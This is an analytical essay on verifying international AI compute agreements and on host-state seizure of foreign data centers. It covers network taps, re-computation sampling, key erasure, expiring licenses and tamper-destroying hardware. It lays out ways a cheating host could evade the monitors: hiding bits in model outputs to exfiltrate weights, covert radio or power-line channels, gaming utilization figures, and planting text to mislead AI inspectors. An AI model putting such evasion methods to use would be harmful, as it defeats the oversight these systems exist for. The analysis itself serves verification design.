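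Rerunning a model takes a fast accelerator, which the verifier may not trust. So a small computer that the verifier does trust gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer. A sabotaged accelerator then can't copy that answer and has to do the computation. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply similar double-checking to the tap itself, using processors from parties that distrust one another.

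The claim is sound in theory, but the design still requires a lot of trust that the building is secure. If the host can run a hidden cable to the pod, the hashes will be accurate but incomplete. Cankaya acknowledges this by making physical security a prerequisite. His design replaces an unsolved problem in chip manufacturing with a physical security problem that guards and cameras might solve, at a continuing cost.

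### How small a violation would the samples catch?

Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the jobs broke the rules. As with server inspections, a larger total doesn't require more checks, but it means more jobs in that 0.1%. His example fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is about 17 million a day.

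More checks would help. Cankaya suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, might eventually replace the auditing room. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day.

Even so, a small operation could go undetected for a while. If a state's hackers made 100,000 forbidden requests a day, 11,000 daily checks would have about a 6% chance of including one on any given day, and about an 85% chance over 30 days. The system would therefore be much better at deterring a state from a permanent program than from a week-long attack. Storing traffic reduces the advantage of a quick attack, because the verifier can check more of it if suspicion arises later.

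These figures also depend on the auditing software recognizing a forbidden request when it examines one. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is simple, but deciding whether code is meant for an attack takes judgment. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors and notes that a host might plant text in the traffic to mislead them. A later version of the software could catch what an earlier one missed, as with the stored logs that Petrie and Aarne propose.

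### What the other layers would add

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that an agreement wouldn't depend on one method. Each layer could in principle verify the whole agreement if the parties implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and model used in each job | Anything that a compromised chip misreports | Existing chips are probably not secure enough and may need replacing |
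| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Encrypted traffic, and data that stays closer to the chip than the tap | Some versions could go on existing hardware; analyzing the traffic is an unsolved problem |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared jobs don't explain | Undeclared work within the margin of error | Needs suitable sensors and trusted computers for re-running jobs |
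| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Schemes confined to a few loyal people | Ready to implement, but of unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Accomplices who lie well | Relatively simple and has precedents |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Well-guarded secrets | Already exists, but third parties struggle to check its findings |

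They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until there has been substantial research, construction and testing.

The analog layer tries to account for every hour that an accelerator runs. One version uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, which could let a host hide work. Suppose a host runs 10,000 accelerators for a month, and the verifier thinks 40% is the best possible utilization. The declared jobs may then seem to fill the whole month. But if the host's engineers have secretly reached 50%, those jobs take only 80% of the time, leaving the equivalent of 2,000 accelerators free all month. The verifier could assume 50% from the start, but an honest host that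 achieved only 40% would then appear to be hiding 2,000 accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest also looking for changes in the pattern of power use, since a more efficient method may alter it.

The layers that rely on people work better when AI projects are large, because more people could report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A violation might involve far fewer people, especially if AI systems take over more of the engineering. But tampering with taps and sensors would add potential informants, as it does when a company cheats.

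### Hiding work inside permitted traffic

A host could try to hide forbidden results inside permitted ones. Several words would often be suitable at a given point in a language model's answer, and the host could encode a message in which one appears. Hiding one bit in each of the 17 billion daily answers would send out about 2 gigabytes a day, enough to get a 140-gigabyte model out of the building in around 66 days.

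Running the model again would reveal this only if an honest repeat gives the same answer. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up a calculation, and these small differences can change a word in the output. Cankaya replies that the host can record the details that affect rounding, such as the chip type, software version, and number of requests processed together. He has demonstrated exact replay with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but his program is a proof of concept that he has not optimized for speed.

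The host could also avoid the tapped link by sending data as radio waves, sound, or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely, and he suggests enclosures, power filters and jamming. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take about 35 years. But the same channel could carry 10.8 megabytes a day, or nearly two million words of plain text. That might be enough for a state that only wanted a forbidden model's answers. Cankaya lists what a cheat could do with so little bandwidth as an open problem.

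Memory checks might help show that no forbidden model is present. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. If the machine had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model, it would answer more slowly. The difference is tiny, since reading local memory takes around 100 nanoseconds and fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used this method over a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

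Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models, because it moves far more data between servers. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can also go on links inside a data center. But according to Baker and colleagues, a tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.

A simpler option is to make the links between pods too slow for large-scale training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected training and ordinary use differently enough to tell them apart. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a device on each pod's outside link that caps average traffic over intervals such as a minute. Unlike a tap, the device would block a forbidden job. It would miss work that fits inside one pod, such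 as fine-tuning a model, as would Petrie and Aarne's network interlock.

### Protecting the host's secrets

Even a host that obeys the rules has reason to fear that the inspectors will steal its secrets. Cankaya's precautions stop the verifier's devices from sending data freely, but a device could still leak one bit with each deliberate failure. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 256 failures, or more than 25 years if the parties allowed ten unexplained failures a year. The auditing room is the most sensitive because the verifier's programmable computers process the host's secrets there. Cankaya thinks the room might need only three racks of equipment, so the host could guard it very closely.

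Encryption causes a different conflict. Taps work only if someone can decrypt the traffic, but good security practice calls for more encryption inside data centers. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that workshop participants found possible conflicts between taps and Security Level 5, a demanding standard for protecting AI systems, and discussed ways around them.

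### The burden of watching the building

Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data center and every device they touch. It also requires monitoring the tap cables, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound emissions. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock would take a staff of about ten per site, allowing for holidays and illness. Fifty sites would need about 500 people, not counting anyone who accompanies repair crews.

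Repairs could add considerably to the inspectors' work. At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators would have up to 84 hardware faults a day. The host could leave some broken accelerators in place, but inspectors would have to watch any repairs it did make or check the machines afterwards.

Cankaya accepts this burden because he doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that a highly capable state can't secretly tamper with. He wants to use cameras and sensors for much of the monitoring and have inspectors examine only random samples of the equipment. He expects governments and companies to accept the system if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Large sites could spread the cost of guards over many accelerators. Hundreds of small sites would be much more expensive to monitor, and a state might choose to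 build that way.

### Data centers that nobody declared

Like random inspections, taps and sensors cover only the sites that a state declares, so a state cheating in secret may well prefer to use a hidden site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* says that preventing undeclared computing is "fully outside" its scope.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking accelerators from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would check the location and owner of each accelerator in a random sample. Satellite images, suppliers' records, informants and intelligence agencies could help find sites that the tracking missed. While a building is under construction, inspectors could also check its design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

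Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. If 1% of them were missing, a state could have nearly 40,000 accelerators in a hidden site, more than twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Smuggled chips add to the problem because their paperwork is false from the start. A rival state that bought tens of thousands of them before signing could let inspectors into every declared data center without revealing the hidden chips.

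If a state violates the agreement at a hidden site, flawless records from its declared sites would give false assurance to governments that treated them as proof that the whole country was complying. The records would still have some value, because they would force the state to keep its violation within the hidden site, which would need its own power, cooling and staff. But finding that site would depend on chip tracking and intelligence work, and better taps would not help.

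### Trials in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. MIRI mentions an Amodo prototype that uses DPUs to limit traffic at the level of a single tray.

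Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the controls, has authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. That independence should make its results more convincing than a developer's own tests. Amodo's post describes both projects as work in progress and gives no results from either.

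The software project *Fides* reports Amodo's assessment of 17 areas of engineering that taps and re-computation would need. It lists four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track, and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count is wrong, but most of the work had evidently not started or was not on track.

*Fides* simulates a small part of such a system. In one demonstration, a device adds a forbidden training step to otherwise permitted work. Random checks have about a 46% chance of detecting it in each period and a more than 99.7% chance over ten periods. The records are artificial and the program doesn't monitor real accelerators, so the result is stronger evidence for the sampling mathematics than for the hardware.

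Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months using existing components, but some of the parts he describes don't exist yet in the form he thinks a treaty would need. One is a purpose-built "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and addressing of network traffic. Researchers have built an active warden using a programmable switch, but Cankaya prefers fixed circuits that are harder to sabotage. He also leaves open how inspectors would securely install the taps and power them.

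### When removing the device is a breach

A smuggler or data-center owner can often remove a control without anyone noticing, or blame a routine fault when it stops reporting. An agreement between states can make removal itself a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a party may refuse to cooperate before anyone detects a forbidden job. The other parties could presume that it is hiding one, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation.

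This makes a removable device much more useful against a covert state. Unplugging a tap costs almost nothing, so C in the condition C + pL > G stays close to zero. But unplugging it also stops the hashes from arriving, so p for that breach can approach 1. To avoid that, the host would have to make the tap's hardware produce plausible hashes that survive a later audit. Moving the tap to an idle machine wouldn't work unless the host could also deceive the guards and cameras.

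The rule still has to allow for accidents. If 200,000 accelerators sit in 500 pods of 400, and each pod has one tap that fails for a day once every two years, the verifier would lose contact with a pod about 250 times a year. A host could easily hide a deliberate removal among so many faults. If each pod had two taps that failed independently, the whole fleet would see both taps in a pod down on the same day only about once every three years, so one such failure would justify an immediate visit. The taps would need separate power supplies, because otherwise one blown fuse could disable both.

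The parties also need to agree on how to respond to technical faults. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as cheating would destroy the agreement, while accepting every excuse would weaken deterrence. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the affected machines, and partial penalties. An automatic pause after a double failure would be especially useful, because the host could then gain little while the parties argued about the cause.

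Removability also helps the inspectors. Cankaya wants the optical parts to be easy to swap, so either side can demand one at short notice and send it to a laboratory. If an attacker finds a flaw in one type of tap, the verifier can replace the taps without replacing the accelerators.

If the host expelled every inspector and unplugged all 1,000 taps, the other parties would have clear evidence of a breach the same day. But the accelerators would keep working, because they don't need the taps to run. Deterrence would then depend on L, the loss the other parties were willing and able to impose, and on whether they could impose it before the host got what it wanted from the accelerators.

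## What is left when a host state seizes the facility?

A government that expels inspectors keeps machines it already controlled, but a government could also seize machines that belong to someone else. Suppose an American company runs a data center abroad, and the host government sends in soldiers, dismisses the foreign staff and declares the site national property. The seizure would be obvious the same day, but the government would now have the accelerators and perhaps the weights of valuable models, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. An off-die control may be able to keep the weights from the government, but the government would still have the chips.

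### The Gulf campuses

Much of the public worry about such a seizure concerns the Persian Gulf. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, a fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati AI company G42 and the rest to American companies operating data centers in the UAE.

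American companies would therefore control most of the chips but not the land they sit on. G42 is to build the campus, and American partners will help operate it, according to DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026). BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* reports that Khazna, which G42 mostly owns, is building the infrastructure for Stargate UAE, a data center planned for OpenAI. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The developers of most data centers in the region have only a long-term right to use the land, according to Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025).

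Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025) that Washington could withdraw export licenses, but that Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers "or even try to seize control of the chips". He was describing bargaining power, not predicting a seizure. He also told TIME, in *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*, that host states could use offshored computing power to influence American foreign policy. A host could do that just by threatening a seizure. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the UAE or Saudi Arabia plans to seize the chips.

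The published terms include little about who would control the machines in a crisis. Egan wrote in July 2025 that the two governments were still working out the details and security measures. An earlier American rule would have required extensive security at some foreign data centers running export-controlled models, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42, reportedly forbade the company to use its chips for surveillance and required it to seek approval before sharing technology with foreign governments or armed forces.

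Such terms bind a company, but a government can change the law the company operates under. Egan notes that Saudi Arabia's ruler can do so within weeks. For Australia, she suggests a model closer to Pine Gap, a secret joint facility that the United States has operated there under a treaty since 1966. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* mentions Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which are usually meant to keep a foreign government's data under that government's law. A treaty or embassy status might provoke a stronger diplomatic response to a seizure. That could raise L, the loss that others impose on the state, but it would not make the servers harder to use.

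### The first minutes

A hypothetical site has 200 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, or 14,400 accelerators. Its American operator stores a trillion-parameter model there. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes.

Door sensors and BMCs can send an alarm when soldiers arrive, but cannot stop them from entering. The operator can use the DPUs to block all network traffic, which prevents the state from copying files out over that network or using the site to get into the operator's systems elsewhere.

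North Korea set off an alarm of this kind in December 2002. According to the IAEA's chronology, the government cut seals and disabled surveillance cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then ordered the agency's inspectors to leave by the end of the month. The IAEA reported this promptly. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear program only after the test.

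The seals gave other governments evidence but did not constrain North Korea. The comparison overstates how long governments would have to respond to the seizure of a data center. North Korea still had to extract plutonium from spent fuel and build a weapon, so almost four years passed between the broken seals and the test. Seized accelerators can be running again within days. On the other hand, plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while accelerators fall behind newer ones within a few. North Korea had also built the reactor itself, so it had no foreign supplier whose support it could lose.

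To do better than an alarm, the operator needs a control that acts before the state gets hold of the weights. Encryption makes this possible:

1. The operator stores the weights at the site only in encrypted form and keeps the master copy of the key abroad.
2. When a server starts, it sends an attestation to the operator's key server. If the report is in order, the key server returns the key in a form that only that server's security hardware can open.
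3. The security hardware, which could be a DPU or a root-of-trust chip, keeps the key in memory that loses its contents without power. It decrypts the weights as the accelerators load them.
4. If something goes wrong, the hardware erases the key and shuts down the server, because the accelerators' own memory holds the weights unencrypted while the model runs.

Erasing a 256-bit key takes a tiny fraction of a second, while overwriting 2 terabytes of data at 5 gigabytes a second would take almost seven minutes, and the state might cut the power before it finished. As long as the encryption holds, the files on the disks are useless without the key, even if the state keeps them for decades.

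In step 4, the hardware should erase the key whenever it goes, say, ten minutes without a fresh signed message from the operator. It should not wait for an order from abroad, because a government planning a raid would probably cut the fiber lines first. Ordinary cable faults would also trigger the erasure, but the operator has other copies of the key and the weights. Once the connection returned, the operator could resend the key, or even the whole model, which would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

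A state that wants to use the chips only has to remove the control. If it wants the model weights, however, removability works in the operator's favor. The key needed to get the weights is stored inside the control, so the state's engineers lose it if they unplug the control.

### How the state could still get the weights

The weights are most exposed while the model is running, and cutting the power doesn't clear them from memory instantly. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds after losing power, and for minutes if chilled. An AI accelerator's memory is in the same package as the processor die, so soldiers couldn't just pull it out and freeze it. But the server should still overwrite the most sensitive data before it shuts down.

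A patient government would start months before the raid. It could recruit a technician, or have the building's maintenance company install a device like the one TEE.fail used to extract attestation keys. Such a device could let the government obtain the decryption key while everything still looked normal, and one compromised server might be enough. Erasing the keys on the day of the seizure would not help if the government already had a copy.

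A host state could act covertly before it openly seizes the facility, and it may do more damage during that covert period. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that companies should expect model weights to be significantly harder to secure in data centers abroad. According to the same article, the United States would have less intelligence capability there to investigate and prevent theft.

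Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger version for their guarantee processors, in which only approved devices can decrypt a model and the weights never leave the sealed enclosure unencrypted. A thief would have to break into an enclosure without triggering the mechanism that wipes its keys. On current servers, an operator can limit the damage more simply by not sending its most valuable weights to the site.

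### The following weeks

The erasure doesn't damage the accelerators. The state can wipe the disks, install a new operating system, and then either run models that other developers have published openly or train its own.

An off-die control might stop the servers from restarting. A root-of-trust chip could reject the firmware, or a BMC could keep the power off. But the state controls the building and has no reason to hide the work, so it can replace these parts as a maintenance job. If a technician needs half an hour per tray to swap the BMC module and adjust the firmware, 20 technicians would finish the site's 3,600 trays in a little over 11 working days.

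Network cards might take longer to replace, because the site has 14,400 of them and the usual suppliers would refuse to sell more. The accelerators in each rack could still exchange data over NVLink, and a slow, ordinary network would be enough to hand out tasks. The state could therefore run finished models on each of the 200 racks separately, and connect the racks for large training runs as smugglers delivered more cards.

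These times are guesses, and a control built deeply into the tray's circuit board would take longer to remove. But the state's maintenance crew could remove an unbound part without help from its scientists. An export official who approved the site because the operator could "shut it down remotely" would have false assurance if the shutdown ran through a replaceable BMC.

### Months without parts or support

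The manufacturer can stop supplying spare parts, repairs and software updates. Russia's seizure of foreign aircraft gives some idea of how much that hurts.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia passed a law that let the airlines register the foreign-owned planes at home and keep flying them. AerCap, the largest lessor, said it had been unable to recover 113 aircraft. Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts and support. By August 2022, Reuters reported that Russian airlines had begun stripping some jets to repair others. A year later, Reuters used customs records to show that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines since May 2022, despite the sanctions. The airlines carried more than 100 million passengers in 2023.

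Losing support therefore made the planes more expensive to run but did not ground the fleet. It would probably hurt a data center even less, because a cluster with a failed accelerator only runs a little slower, whereas an airline cannot safely fly a plane with a failed engine. Other countries could also impound planes that landed outside Russia, but a data center stays in the host state.

At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training, the site would lose at most about 37% of its accelerators in three years, even if every fault were fatal and nobody repaired anything. If only one fault in five were fatal, it would lose about 9%. The state could lower both figures by reusing working parts from broken trays. After three years, newer chips elsewhere might have reduced the site's value more than the breakdowns had.

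The comparison with airliners also makes the state's position look better than it is. An airline can wait for parts because a 15-year-old airliner can still carry passengers, but an accelerator left idle for a year loses much of its most useful period.

### Licenses that run out

Denying the state use of the chips requires the accelerators themselves to stop working. One way is to make them require a license that expires, as the embedded off-switches would. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that manufacturers start with firmware licenses tied to the terms of an export license, as an extra precaution where diversion is likely. A seizure is openly adversarial, and the state might soon defeat the firmware on today's chips.

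If the licenses did hold, the state would get whatever computing it could do before they expired. Here is how much that would be for the site's 200 racks, running at 40% of their peak speed, if the last renewal came just before the raid:

| License period | 8-bit operations the state could perform | Longest break in contact an honest site could survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 × 10^24 | 1 day |
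| 7 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| 90 days | 2 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| No license, 4 years of use | 3 × 10^27 | No limit |

With a 90-day license, the state could finish a training run that used 20 times the computation at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A seven-day license would reduce this to about 1.6 times that threshold, and most of the seven days might pass before the state's engineers had the site working again.

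The parties could shorten the three-month interval between firmware updates that Petrie and colleagues propose, but only before a seizure. Afterwards, the state could refuse the update with the shorter interval, and the chips would keep running until the old interval expired.

Ansari describes a RAND proposal called "offline licensing", under which a GPU falls back to 1% of its performance when its license expires. The 200 racks would then do the work of two. Ansari notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so hardware licensing is commercially familiar. But a host state could use a government laboratory to try to remove the lock, a resource Intel's customers normally lack.

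The table's last column shows the main objection to short licenses, which is that they expire whether the host or someone else has cut the cable. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that Iran attacked Bahraini and Emirati data centers early in its war with the United States and Israel, and that its Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus in a video. The Gulf research institute AGSI observes that Amazon's data centers have backup power and internet connections, but that their physical security is mainly meant to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. A war could therefore cut an ally's data center off for a week, and a seven-day license would then shut down the chips that had survived the attack.

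### Hardware that destroys itself

A license deters the state only if its engineers can't remove the check. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently when someone tampers with it, and they describe three ways to do it:

- **Capacitors** store charge during normal operation and send a damaging voltage into the chip when a sensor detects tampering. This needs no change to the die, so it suits a retrofit.
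- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip so that closing them makes it useless, but only in a new chip.
- **Nanothermite**, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface after a small electrical pulse. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

The sensors could include a fine conducting mesh around the enclosure, since cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. The state might wait for the battery to run down, so the designer would have to make a low battery trigger the response as well. Accelerators that an honest owner left in storage too long would then destroy themselves.

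A less violent design uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from the mesh's electrical properties. The accelerator needs this key to decrypt its firmware. Cutting the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key, without a battery. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a state would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

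Self-destruction does not by itself stop a seizure. Petrie and colleagues deliberately separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Soldiers could therefore take over the building, leave the enclosures shut, and keep using the chips. An expiring license would give the state a reason to open the enclosures, since it would have to remove the license check to keep the chips running. The tamper response is what stops it from doing so. An off-die retrofit therefore needs both the license and the enclosure to deny the state the chips.

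Even with both, the state can sacrifice some racks for practice. If every rack had its own enclosure, the engineers could ruin ten racks while learning a reliable method and still have 190. A method that worked on half of those would leave them with 95 usable racks. Smaller enclosures around each tray or chip would force them to repeat the work more often, which might matter if the chips were useful for only a few years.

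A false alarm also does far more damage if the device destroys hardware than if it erases keys. Restoring a key takes minutes. Wrecking one rack of 72 accelerators would cost about $2.5 million at Earthmade's price of about $35,000 each, and Blackwell accelerators cost more than the ones Earthmade bought. An operator could reasonably have its keys erased at the first sign of trouble, but would want much stronger evidence before allowing a device to destroy the hardware.

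### A switch in the supplier's hands

The supplier could keep the power to turn the chips off instead of waiting for licenses to expire. Bloomberg, citing its sources, reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, could already remotely disable those at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so.

Nobody has publicly tested ASML's switch in a seizure, and ASML has advantages that Nvidia lacks. Its machines need frequent servicing and updates, and it has no real competitor, so even an invader who defeated the switch might struggle to keep them running, whereas accelerators can work for years without a visit from Nvidia. TSMC would also presumably want its machines disabled if an invader were about to take them. When the host state seizes a facility, the local authorities can cut the connection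 before any order to disable the hardware arrives.

Host governments have reasons to reject such a switch. Saudi and Emirati data rules already favored hosting data inside the country, especially for government and regulated industries, according to War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication. Abu Dhabi has signed a $3.54 billion agreement with Microsoft and a G42 subsidiary for a cloud to run public services, according to Arab News. If that cloud used chips with a foreign off-switch, Washington could threaten services unrelated to AI weapons or stolen models.

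Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical. He rates remote disablement as needing research and development in engineering terms, but as politically speculative because it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable. He contrasts it with the IAEA, which can't switch off its member states' reactors. American law may not require remote disablement, since a provision of the Chip Security Act bars reading it as requiring kill switches.

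Others could also misuse the switch. A hacker who stole the supplier's keys or found a flaw in the switch might turn off a country's data centers. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor in the control and use it to stop accelerators openly, or to introduce small errors that slowly spoil a rival's work. They compare the second method to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

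One response, described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is for two rival blocs to share control of the device. Each bloc could supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Each could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. This arrangement would prevent either bloc from secretly using a backdoor in its own processor. But either bloc might still be able to stop the device by changing its processor's output, and the host state might not belong to either bloc.

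Governments could also vote on licenses. If every member had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut the site down. If a majority had to vote to stop it, the host would be safer from one hostile government, but its allies could block a shutdown after it seized the site. The governments would have to decide for themselves who bears the risk of abuse, because cryptography can't determine which voting rule they should use.

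The same hardware could instead protect the host. Petrie and colleagues describe a device that gives a state private access to a foreign model, which the developer can never withdraw, but prevents the state from copying or changing the model. They also suggest that such hardware might support rules that irrevocably allow certain workloads. A host might accept licenses for large training runs if its hospitals and ministries could never lose their computers. After a seizure, though, the state could keep running everything on the permanent list, so the supplier would have to give up some of its ability to deny use in return for the host's consent.

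### What others can still impose

A state that seizes a data center openly has accepted that others will know. In the condition C + pL > G, p is therefore close to 1, provided the response comes in time to matter, and deterrence requires

C + L > G

Erasing keys reduces G because the host state can't use the model weights it seizes. Reliable licenses reduce G further by limiting how long the chips run. An unbound retrofit adds only a few weeks and some spare parts to C, so most of the deterrence against taking the chips has to come from L.

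A host state that seized the facility would most obviously lose future chip supply. The UAE's arrangement would give American operators about 400,000 chips a year, worth roughly $14 billion at Earthmade's price, and G42 another 100,000, worth $3.5 billion. After one year, a host that seized the American share would gain $14 billion worth of chips and give up its own $3.5 billion a year, along with the local benefits of the American sites. After three years, it would gain $42 billion worth of chips, though the oldest would have lost value, and would give up no more in yearly shipments than before. The threat of cutting off supply therefore weakens as the campus fills up.

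The United States could impose other losses on a rich state with interests abroad. Arab News reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to increase its investments in the United States to $440 billion over ten years. Washington could freeze such assets or withdraw military protection. Western governments immobilized about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia kept the aircraft anyway. A freeze deters only if the host expects it and values the assets more than what it hopes to gain from the seizure. A government already under heavy sanctions has much less to lose.

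The host's expectation depends on whether Washington would carry out the punishment. CSIS describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion because they have the cheap energy that American sites lack. Cutting American companies off from that energy would hurt them too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, argue that the Trump administration has given away all its leverage over the UAE to keep its support during the war. If they are right, L could be small even though the UAE has a lot that Washington could take away.

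Disabling the chips would not help much against a host that wanted leverage and had no use for the computing. Suppose a tenth of an American company's capacity were in one country, and the government there threatened to close the site during a dispute. If the accelerators destroyed themselves, the company would lose the same capacity that the government had threatened to shut down. Spare capacity elsewhere would protect the company better, because it could then refuse the host's demands.

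Governments can also limit G in advance. Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and among its closest allies, while supplying other partners with less computing power than frontier training requires. A supplier could also release chips in stages, so that the next shipment is always worth more to the host than the chips already installed. But this would slow the campus's buildout, and a host in a hurry could seek a better offer from a Chinese supplier.
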